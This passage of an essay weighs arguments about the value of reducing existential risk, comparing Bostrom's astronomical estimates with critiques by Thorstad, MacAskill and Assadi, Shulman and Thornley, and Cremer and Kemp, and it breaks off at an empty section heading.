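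### A hundredth of a percentage point or a billion tonnes

Suppose a donor can pay for one of two projects. The first lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If only the 8.2 billion people alive now count, it saves 820,000 lives in expectation.

The second keeps a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. At Bressler's mortality cost of carbon, this prevents about 226,000 deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1 °C, and about 107,000 if it stops at 2.4 °C. Bressler's high estimate is 678,000.

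The extinction project saves 3.6 times as many lives on the central estimate and only 1.2 times as many on the high one. If it cost four times as much, the donor should probably choose the climate project. The donor would also want to know how good the evidence is that each project works. This is an ordinary decision between two ways of saving lives, and a reasonable person could choose either.

If we replace 8.2 billion people with Bostrom's 10¹⁶, the extinction project saves a trillion lives in expectation, 4.4 million times as many as the climate project's 226,000. It could cost a million times as much and still save more expected lives per dollar. Even a project that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 44 billion, a change nobody could measure, would save as many lives in expectation as the climate project.

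The climate project still prevents the same 226,000 deaths, but they are now negligible because the donor changed one number on the other side of the comparison. Even the case for the climate project would now depend almost entirely on whether a billion tonnes affects the chance of extinction, since changing that chance by more than 1 in 44 billion would outweigh all the deaths the project prevents directly.

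### Surviving this century and ten million more

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that value adds up across lives, but objects to how Bostrom and others estimate the number of lives.

Bostrom's calculation treats a small cut in risk as a small chance of securing the whole billion years. But to last that long, humanity must avoid extinction in each of ten million centuries. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so requires keeping the risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the people who worry most about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, about a hundred thousand times higher. So the apparently tiny reduction in Bostrom's example could require an enormous reduction in risk in every century to come.

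Thorstad recalculates the expected number of future lives, assuming a constant risk of extinction r in each century. If v people live in each century, the number is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives falls to 4 billion, fewer than the number of people alive today. At 1 per cent it falls to about 10¹¹, and at 0.1 per cent to about 10¹².

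The estimates for space settlement also shrink but remain huge. In a scenario from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, people settle the Milky Way and 10³⁶ lives follow. With a risk of 20 per cent a century, Thorstad's version still gives 4 × 10²⁵ lives, because he generously spreads the population evenly over time, as if the galaxy were full from the start. At that level of risk, the chance of lasting even a thousand centuries is about 1 in 10⁹⁷.

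In the same model, cutting this century's risk by f and leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged gains vf/r lives. Eliminating this century's risk means f = r, so the gain is v, one century's worth of people, however high the risk was. This is because a higher risk per century makes extinction more likely this century but also shortens the future that survivors can expect. The table applies the formula to the 0.01-point cut in the donor's choice.

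| What counts | Expected lives saved | Multiple of the 226,000 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people alive now | 820,000 | 3.6 |
| 10 billion people a century, 20% risk each century | 5 million | 22 |
| 10 billion people a century, 1% risk | 100 million | 440 |
| 10 billion people a century, 0.1% risk | 1 billion | 4,400 |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, no further risk | 1 trillion | 4.4 million |

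If the risk is 20 per cent in each century, the climate project could again be the better choice, because differences in cost could outweigh a factor of 22.

Thorstad finds the same problem in a widely cited case for biosecurity. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 per cent of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and estimated a cost of between 12.5 cents and $1,600 for each year of life saved. Thorstad instead assumed a total risk of 20 per cent a century and that the spending would affect only the present century. The low estimate rose to $250 and the high estimate to $3.1 million. He compares these with a benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities.

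Defenders of the large numbers can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Toby Ord and others think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which new technology has made the risk unusually high, and that it will later fall to a very low level and stay there. If so, surviving this century would secure most of the future, and Bostrom's calculation is roughly right. Thorstad agrees that this hypothesis would rescue the argument but doubts it. People would have to keep the risk extremely low for longer than any institution has existed. If one generation runs a 1 in 10 risk and the target is one in a million per century, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

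The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Defenders have a powerful reply, because an expected-value calculation doesn't require them to be confident in the time of perils. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 1 per cent a century, and a 1 per cent chance that it falls almost to zero and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people live. The expected number of future lives is then about 10¹⁴, a thousand times Thorstad's figure for constant risk. This restores the large numbers, but nearly all of the value comes from a scenario that the person doing the calculation considers 99 per cent likely to be false.

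### Falling birth rates

A region's capacity to hold people is also a poor guide to how many will live there. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if birth rates settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. If that number is 25 billion, the donor's extinction project would save about 2.5 million lives in expectation, 11 times the toll from the billion tonnes.

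The population could grow again if some groups keep having large families or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, because birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, and decades of washing machines and fertility treatment haven't stopped the decline. But forecasts of births over many centuries are speculative, as is the forecast that people will fill the galaxy. Thorstad points out that digital minds programmed to multiply would be more likely than humans to fill the space available. The largest estimates therefore depend heavily on whether such minds are possible and whether their lives would have value.

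Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that if the future population is modest, wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. A disaster that does a tenth or a hundredth as much damage as extinction is worth a lot of effort to prevent, particularly if it is more likely.

Thorstad also tests a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling other stars within a thousand years. Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One gives people today 10,000 extra years of healthy life, and the other makes extinction in the next thousand years slightly less likely. If settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, lowering extinction risk does more good as long as the continuing risk is below 1.34 per cent a century. If each new colony instead needs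 a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the risk must be below about 0.145 per cent a century.

### When value doesn't simply add up

Some views don't judge an outcome by its total well-being. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the example of ten billion people who each have a well-being of 1. We can either double everyone's well-being to 2 or create new people with a well-being of 1.5. Someone who goes by the total will prefer to create new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, but someone who goes by the average will always prefer to help the existing people, because no number of new people can raise the average above 1.5.

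Averages seem to protect present people from enormous numbers, but the protection disappears if the choice takes place in a world that already contains many other beings. Suppose there is a background population of N beings, with average well-being a, who will have lived whatever anyone decides. Adding n people with well-being w changes the average by

n(w − a)/(N + n)

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − a)/N, so doubling the number of new people roughly doubles the benefit. Someone who cares about averages will then make nearly the same choices as someone who cares about totals and counts each life by how far it is above a.

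The background population may well be that large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, very cautiously, that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. If their average well-being was close to zero, adding 10¹⁶ people with a well-being of 1.5 would raise the overall average more than a million times as much as doubling the well-being of the ten billion. Some egalitarian views change similarly and come close to a theory that adds up everyone's well-being but gives extra weight to the worst off.

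This reply is strong for a future on Earth, because 10¹⁶ lives is far fewer than the number of past mammals. It works less well for 10⁵² lives, which would far outnumber all the animals that have ever lived here, although inhabited planets elsewhere could make the background population far larger. It also seems strange that the well-being of Ice Age rodents should affect how much to spend on asteroid defense. Tarsney and Thomas answer that people who ignore everything outside their own influence are no longer trying to make the world as a whole better, and that two people who share such a view can work against each other because they live at different times.

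Their result doesn't apply to people who think that lives that never begin are no loss. On that view, Bostrom wrote in 2003, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he placed "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would still be very important, but it wouldn't dominate everything else, and the best use of someone's time would depend on detailed comparisons.

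He then added that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that people alive today could live long enough to share in the settlement of space, perhaps for billions of years, the expected benefit to them might be astronomical too. But they would have to survive until then, so someone concerned mainly with people alive today should want technology to advance quickly as well as safely. This reasoning would justify existing people in accepting more risk than a total utilitarian would, so it fits poorly with making the prevention of extinction the main concern.

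### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

In a short dialogue from 2009, Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The mugger promises to come back the next day with a reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until it is large enough to make up for Pascal's doubts. Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, and the general willingness to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one is called fanaticism.

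Most people think Pascal made a mistake, but Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that it is surprisingly hard to say what the mistake was. A 99 per cent chance of saving ten people seems better than the certainty of saving one. Multiplying that chance by 0.99 again to save a hundred seems better still. After 1,833 such steps, each saving ten times as many people, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. Anyone who prefers the one certain life to this gamble has to reject one of the steps, or else hold that each option can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

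Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. Beyond some point, a larger prize would add almost no value, so the mugger couldn't make the offer much better by promising more. But the value of helping someone would then depend on how close the world already is to the limit, and so, absurdly, on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a worse problem. It is hard to believe that there is also a limit on how bad suffering can be, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If a happy Earth would nearly reach the limit on goodness, and badness has no limit, then a chance of more than about 1 in 10²² of a future devoted to suffering would make human survival bad in expectation.

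These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that fanaticism is correct. By the end of Wilkinson's chain, the prize is 10¹⁸³³ lives, far more than the accessible universe could hold. A person could reasonably be more confident that Pascal should keep his wallet than that every step in the chain is an improvement.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the case for protecting the long-term future doesn't depend on fanaticism, at least for whole societies. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets to avoid risks of about one in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. A large public programme could plausibly change the chance of extinction by more than that. They concede that the matter is less clear for individual donors, whose money makes a much smaller difference.

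The reply works for programmes of the right size, but not for Bostrom's own examples, in which the change in risk is 1 in 100 million or 1 in 10²⁰. Even a programme with a respectable chance of preventing extinction this century might get nearly all of its expected value from the slim chance that humanity then survives for millions of centuries or fills the galaxy. Someone who refuses to let slim chances dominate could accept the first probability and still ignore most of the astronomical value.

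### Probabilities without a track record

Calculating expected value also requires an estimate of how much a project changes the chance of human extinction, and there is no record of past human extinctions to base it on. In biosecurity, for example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate how many biological catastrophes to expect in a century, and their highest estimate was 12,500 times their lowest.

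With ordinary numbers, people can often tolerate that much uncertainty. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, an error of a billionth of a percentage point changes the answer by 100,000 lives. The direction of the effect may also be uncertain. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines might let one escape. If its vaccines lower the chance of extinction by 3 in 100 million and its accidents raise it by 4 in 100 million, the expected gain of 300 million lives from the vaccines becomes a net loss of 100 million, and nobody can estimate either probability that precisely.

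Greaves and MacAskill answer that people are more ignorant about some things than others. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, so the benefits of tracking them are fairly well understood. Thorstad reports Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each.

The asteroid case is good evidence that people can sometimes know how to make extinction less likely. It is less useful as a model for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, which most people in the field now consider much more dangerous, because neither has an equivalent of the crater record. The 14-cent figure also depends on the assumed number of future lives. Thorstad concludes from his three corrections that if careful researchers overlooked background risk and birth rates, they have probably overlooked other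 factors, so the value of reducing even a well-understood risk can be very uncertain.

### A longtermist case against maxipok

Some of the sharpest recent criticism of maxipok comes from people who share Bostrom's concern for the far future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if nobody acts, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let P and K be the same quantities after the action. The gain is

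(P − P₀)K₀ + P(K − K₀)

The left-hand part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand part, which maxipok leaves out, comes from making a surviving future better or worse.

They use a hypothetical world government to illustrate the danger. Suppose terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove it. The government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and give authorities more control over citizens, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the future without it is worth 1, the formula gives a net change of 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Under maxipok, people should still create the government, even though it does five times as much harm as good.

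Maxipok would still be a good guide if few likely futures fell between the very good and the nearly worthless. One reason to expect this is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is best and pursue it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people can discover what is right and not care. A dictator might even avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

The best use of resources could also be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. But several groups with different values might divide space between them. If a third went to people who used it in the best way, the future would have roughly a third of the possible value.

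A defender of maxipok could say instead that every change other than an existential catastrophe fades over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi think that decisions made this century could become permanent, for instance if AI systems enforced a constitution indefinitely or if the first groups to settle distant star systems could always defend them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the argument, objected that most such permanent arrangements would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes and maxipok would still cover most of what matters. The objection narrows the practical disagreement, but it doesn't apply to the world government case, where the loss is only 5 per cent.

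This broader view offers more ways to improve the far future but gives little more weight to people who die from heat or polluted air. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", which they define as events that could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. For Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, that threshold is ten trillion lives. The 83 million deaths in Bressler's projection fall far below it, unless they also cause lasting changes to institutions or values.

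### Spending that present people would support

Governments can have good reasons to reduce extinction risk even if all the astronomical numbers are wrong. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue this using the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a much higher threshold than the usual 10 per cent of the world's population.

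They start from Ord's 2020 estimates of a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century, a 3 per cent risk from engineered pandemics and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85 per cent chance of a global catastrophe in a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during that decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

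Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over the decade and expect the measures to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
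2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even without counting benefits to future generations. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With less cautious assumptions throughout, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

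The 0.1-percentage-point estimate is the weak point. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That is a plausible guess, but on their most cautious assumptions the programme fails if the true reduction is below about 0.062 percentage points. The pandemic measures have firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. This estimate has some basis in experience, because pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century.

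Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not base its policy on arguments like Bostrom's. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, the government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for very small reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Voters might accept modest spending on projects that mainly benefit the far future, such as shelters from which survivors could rebuild. At $5 a year from each American, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk nearly as much as the extreme one, because the most effective measures are also good value for people alive now.

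Air pollution and climate change still count in this kind of analysis, because it applies the same dollar value to every life saved. Preventing the 650 deaths a year that Chen and colleagues attribute to electricity for American data centres would be worth $7.7 billion a year at the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life. Shulman and Thornley also list the move from fossil fuels to renewable energy among the measures that may cost too much for one country alone but are worth it for a group of countries that share the cost.

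Their figures also allow a rough comparison with cutting carbon emissions. A 0.1-point reduction in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so the $400 billion programme costs $80,000 per life saved. Bressler's central estimate is one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so cutting emissions would match that cost per life at about $18 a tonne. With the more optimistic 0.5-point reduction, the catastrophe programme costs $16,000 per life, and carbon cuts would have to cost less than $4 a tonne to match it. Cutting emissions from coal would also prevent deaths from air pollution, which would justify paying more per tonne. Bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000, less than either version of the catastrophe programme.

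## Cremer and Kemp's case against the dominant approach to existential risk

The best-known critique of this way of thinking came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp released the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2024. They think the study of human extinction is valuable and overdue, but worry that most of it grew out of one set of values and that advice based on those values could make a catastrophe more likely. In outline, they argue that:

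1. One approach, which they call techno-utopian, dominates existential risk studies.
2. Most people don't share its values.
3. Its definitions of existential risk contain those values, often without saying so, and are too vague for two researchers to apply them and reach the same answer.
4. It examines dangers one at a time and neglects what makes societies vulnerable to them.
5. Its recommendations may therefore raise the risk that its supporters want to lower.

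Someone could accept the first four claims and still reject the fifth, because people with unusual values and vague definitions can give good advice. The fifth claim needs evidence about particular recommendations.

### Does anyone hold the techno-utopian view?

The approach combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond the human, such as living as digital minds with much longer and happier lives. On this view, a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, losing that future would be an existential catastrophe, and people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent it.

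This is a fair description of Bostrom's papers from 2002, 2003 and 2013. Cremer and Kemp also find the approach in popular books, including Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They call it an "ideal type", a simplified model that authors match to different degrees, much as countries differ in how capitalist they are.

As evidence of the dominant approach's influence, Cremer and Kemp report that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a 2018 paper with an alternative framework had 24. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's papers were 19 and 8 years old, so they averaged about 39 citations per paper per year, against about 8 for the newer one. That ratio of roughly five to one is still large, but some of the citations will have come from critics.

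Other authors fit the description less well. Ord also appeals to duties to past generations, and Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes works even if future people count for nothing. Some researchers in the field say they have never felt drawn to transhumanism or strong longtermism. An ideal type can have exceptions like these, but they limit what critics can infer from it. Cremer and Kemp accept that each of their objections applies only to publications that rely on the element in question. For example, if Bostrom's ideas about surveillance are dangerous, that doesn't count against Shulman and Thornley's vaccine research.

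### Unpopular values

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of them men. That survey covers only people who had joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept its ideas.

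Later surveys of the public mostly support Cremer and Kemp's claim. Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues cared about extinction but ranked it below problems such as healthcare and poverty.

Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody knows which moral theory is right, so people who take risks on behalf of humanity should find out what the rest of humanity wants. They don't deny that an unpopular view can be correct, as opposition to slavery was when few people shared it. Their argument seems to apply less to abolitionists, who asked people to stop harming others, than to a group that builds a dangerous technology to reach a future it values and exposes everyone else to the danger without asking them.

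These ideas matter more because the field has sought political influence and gained some. By 2021, a report by the UN Secretary-General had discussed existential risks and Britain's prime minister had referred to Ord. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite a later speech to the European Parliament that echoed a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI".

### What counts as losing humanity's potential

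Bostrom's 2013 paper ties existential risk to technological maturity, so readers can see the values behind its definition and reject them. Later definitions refer only to humanity's "potential" or to "expected value". Cremer and Kemp think these more neutral words make the values harder to notice. They point out that Ord leaves "potential" open in theory but devotes much of his last chapter to settling space.

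Ord proposes that humanity postpone settling disagreements about values until it reaches "existential security", where existential risk is very low. It would then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide together what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that people can't tell whether they have protected their potential until they know what it is. They grant that some events, such as a large asteroid strike, would remove nearly every future that anyone might want, but people disagree about less extreme cases. Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should find a long future without industry abhorrent.

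That example is weaker than they suggest. Nearly half of all children in pre-industrial societies died before they grew up, and a person doesn't need to be a utilitarian or hope to settle other galaxies to think a permanent return to those conditions would be terrible. The contented, static society is a better example because it is hard to call it a catastrophe without relying on Bostrom's particular hopes for the future.

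The vagueness also has practical consequences. The definitions don't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Take MacAskill and Assadi's imaginary world government, which prevents extinction but makes the future 5 per cent worse. A follower of maxipok should oppose creating it if a 5 per cent loss is "drastic", because creating it would then be an existential catastrophe, but should otherwise support it. Thresholds for a global catastrophe are also somewhat arbitrary, but other researchers can at least apply a figure such as 10 per cent of humanity.

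Expected-value calculations can hide value judgements behind numbers in a similar way, and the numbers are easy to get wrong. Cremer and Kemp themselves, for example, mistakenly describe Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ years of life as 10⁵⁴ people.

### Four subjects instead of one

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects so that researchers can study dangers without first agreeing on what makes a future good.

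| Subject | What researchers study | An example of a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction ethics | Whether human extinction would be good or bad, and why | Is extinction much worse than a war that kills 99 per cent of people? |
| Existential ethics | Which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the far future | Would it be a disaster if technology stopped improving but everyone lived well? |
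| Catastrophic risks | What contributes to global catastrophes, and how likely they are | Could heat, crop failure and war together kill a tenth of humanity? |
| Extinction risks | What contributes to the chance that everyone dies | Could a global catastrophe leave too few survivors to recover? |

Extinction ethics and existential ethics are mostly philosophy, while the study of catastrophic and extinction risks is mostly science. A climate scientist could estimate the chance that warming kills a tenth of humanity without deciding whether it matters that some people will never be born. Separating the fields would also help to prevent journalists from reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, as they have done repeatedly.

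Values would still affect the science, for instance when researchers choose a threshold for catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp accept that judging whether a precaution is worth taking also requires some existential ethics.

Their scheme helps less with harms below the threshold. The 83 million deaths in Bressler's projection would count as a catastrophic risk only if they contributed to something larger. They might also come up in existential ethics, which includes how to organise present societies, but none of the scheme's subjects is devoted to them. Under the division, the future's potential no longer dominates the definition of what to study. This removes one reason for overlooking those deaths but doesn't provide a reason to prioritise them.

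### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Climate scientists and disaster researchers often divide risk into four parts. In a heatwave, the hazard is the hot weather and the exposure is the number of people in it. Their vulnerability includes anything that makes them more likely to die, such as heart disease or a home that traps heat. The last part is response risk, the danger that comes from a protective measure. If a city buys thousands of air conditioners that run on coal power, it will prevent deaths from heat but cause some from soot.

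Cremer and Kemp argue that most of the well-known books on existential risk concentrate on hazards, usually engineered pandemics, AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. This can make a danger look smaller than it is. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, for example, might not seem capable of causing a global catastrophe. But if the world relied on it to hide several degrees of warming, and a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for years, the warming would return quickly, when the survivors could least cope with it. For similar reasons, Cremer and Kemp object to asking whether each hazard, including climate change, could kill everyone by itself.

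Cremer and Kemp connect the focus on hazards with technological determinism, the belief that technology advances whatever people decide. Bostrom has conjectured that if technological development continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. If so, banning dangerous inventions makes little sense, and the best plan may be to develop protective ones first, which the field calls differential technological development. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know years in advance which inventions will be safer, and why steering many linked technologies would be easier than banning a few.

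Critics replied that a country may fall behind its rivals if it gives up a militarily useful technology, but loses nothing by developing a better vaccine. The paper hardly discusses this obvious answer. Cremer and Kemp's main counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and research seems to have declined after a 1976 convention banned hostile uses. This shows that governments can renounce a technology. But changing the weather was an unreliable weapon, and a technology that companies can also sell at a large profit would be much harder to give up.

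The criticism of hazard-by-hazard research is also less true than it was. Some of the measures Shulman and Thornley discuss, such as protective equipment and shelters, reduce exposure and vulnerability to many dangers. Cremer and Kemp admit that a full assessment of all four parts is harder to carry out. It may also be harder for other researchers to replicate, although replicability is one of the things Cremer and Kemp want.

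### Safer AI or slower AI

Their first example of a poor recommendation concerns AI, which Ord considers the largest source of existential risk over the next century. Cremer and Kemp complain that *The Precipice* recommends research on aligned AI, meaning advanced AI that acts in line with human values, instead of delaying or stopping the development of advanced AI. Ord acknowledges that slowing down could reduce the danger. Cremer and Kemp note that the existential risk field is often willing to restrict dangerous research on viruses, and suspect that it treats AI differently because AI is central to the future that techno-utopians want.

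They may be right about some people's motives, but the recommendation doesn't follow from techno-utopian values. Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic implies that a ten-year pause in AI would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than about 1 in 100 million. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that astronomical stakes favour delaying AI. A techno-utopian who opposes a pause must therefore think that it wouldn't work, perhaps because nobody could enforce it or because the least careful developers would take the lead. Many people who don't hold techno-utopian values think the same.

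Techno-utopian values do affect the case for a permanent ban on advanced AI. If humanity needs advanced AI to reach technological maturity, then giving it up forever meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp describe this as a trap in which people must either build technologies that might destroy them or suffer the catastrophe of not building them. But people could also delay for decades or even centuries, and by Bostrom's arithmetic the loss would be small.

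Advice from the field has also changed since 2021. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The demand for public support is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted. The leading laboratories did not pause in 2023, and many safety researchers still prefer other measures. But it is no longer accurate to say that people in this field rarely ask how to stop a dangerous technology.

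### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

The second example is Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers the possibility that some future invention will destroy civilisation by default. For instance, someone might discover an easy way to make a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. If millions of people could make one, a tiny murderous minority would be enough to ruin the world.

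Bostrom concluded that civilisation could survive such an invention only with very effective policing and global governance. In one version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials watch for signs of danger, with AI to help prevent abuse, and can send police or drones to intervene.

Cremer and Kemp see a serious response risk, because a government with these powers could make itself impossible to remove. They also doubt that the scheme would work, citing reviews that found little evidence that mass surveillance had prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as armies and large technology companies, often control the surveillance themselves.

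Bostrom's defenders reply that the paper makes a conditional argument. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published the paper in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, then promoted it in a magazine article and a talk with more than 2.5 million views.

Cremer and Kemp go too far when they call the scheme Bostrom's "preferred solution", since he proposes it on the condition that his hypothesis is true, which it may not be. But this condition is a weaker defence than his defenders suggest. Bostrom writes in the policy box that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to exist before anyone invents the technology. Governments would then have to build it without knowing whether the hypothesis was true.

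The danger they describe is also a reason for longtermists to reject the scheme. Suppose surveillance would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by two. If tyranny would destroy most of the future's value, existential risk would rise. MacAskill and Assadi used similar reasoning against their imaginary world government. So researchers should count response risk, and they can do that without giving up longtermism.

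### Emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Kemp calls the tendency to use crises this way the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions later supported a large surveillance network. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to extinction threats because they threatened whole societies. They led the United States to expand official secrecy and to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead.

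They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. It is hard to tell whether the provisions caused the deaths, because a government that prepares badly might both have more deaths and use more emergency provisions.

The history gives good reason to write time limits and independent oversight into any emergency law, but it is weaker evidence against existential risk researchers in particular. Generals and politicians expanded nuclear secrecy in the name of national security decades before Bostrom wrote about technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp claim that an even larger threat would make an even better excuse. That is plausible, but they don't give an example of a government that has used techno-utopian arguments in this way.

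### Asking citizens

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their assumptions, borrow better methods from other fields, and recruit people with different values and backgrounds. They also want groups of ordinary citizens to deliberate on recommendations before governments adopt them. Experts would still do research and give advice.

One reason is that diverse groups may make better decisions. Cremer and Kemp cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which people take turns improving a group's solution to a problem, each continuing until their own methods run out. Experts with similar training tend to get stuck at the same point, while somebody in a diverse group can usually see another improvement. A diverse group can therefore outperform a group of the best individuals.

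But everyone in the model agrees on which of two answers is better. People who disagree about whether to count future lives, or about whether a static society is a catastrophe, don't agree on that. The model is a good argument for including ecologists and historians in a study of how societies collapse, but it doesn't show that voting will produce the right trade-off between lives now and lives in a million years.

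Their other reason is that democracy may prevent the worst decisions. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and are less likely to go to war, and that women's suffrage made violent conflict less likely still. In surveys, the public shows little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. Citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended far-reaching policies, including laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature. Cremer and Kemp also think it "vanishingly unlikely" that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an intergalactic utopia.

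This is their best argument for democratic control, since a citizens' assembly can reject a monstrous plan without a theory of population ethics. But democratic control is not a complete safeguard, because frightened voters can support harsh measures too. Many people approved of severe restrictions on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and public opinion did little to limit them, whether or not they were justified.

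Caution about one danger can also increase another. As evidence that citizens take catastrophic risks seriously, Cremer and Kemp cite the view of many experts that the public is too cautious about nuclear power. But if public opposition to a nuclear plant keeps a coal plant running, more people die from soot every year, which would be a response risk created by democracy.

### People without a vote

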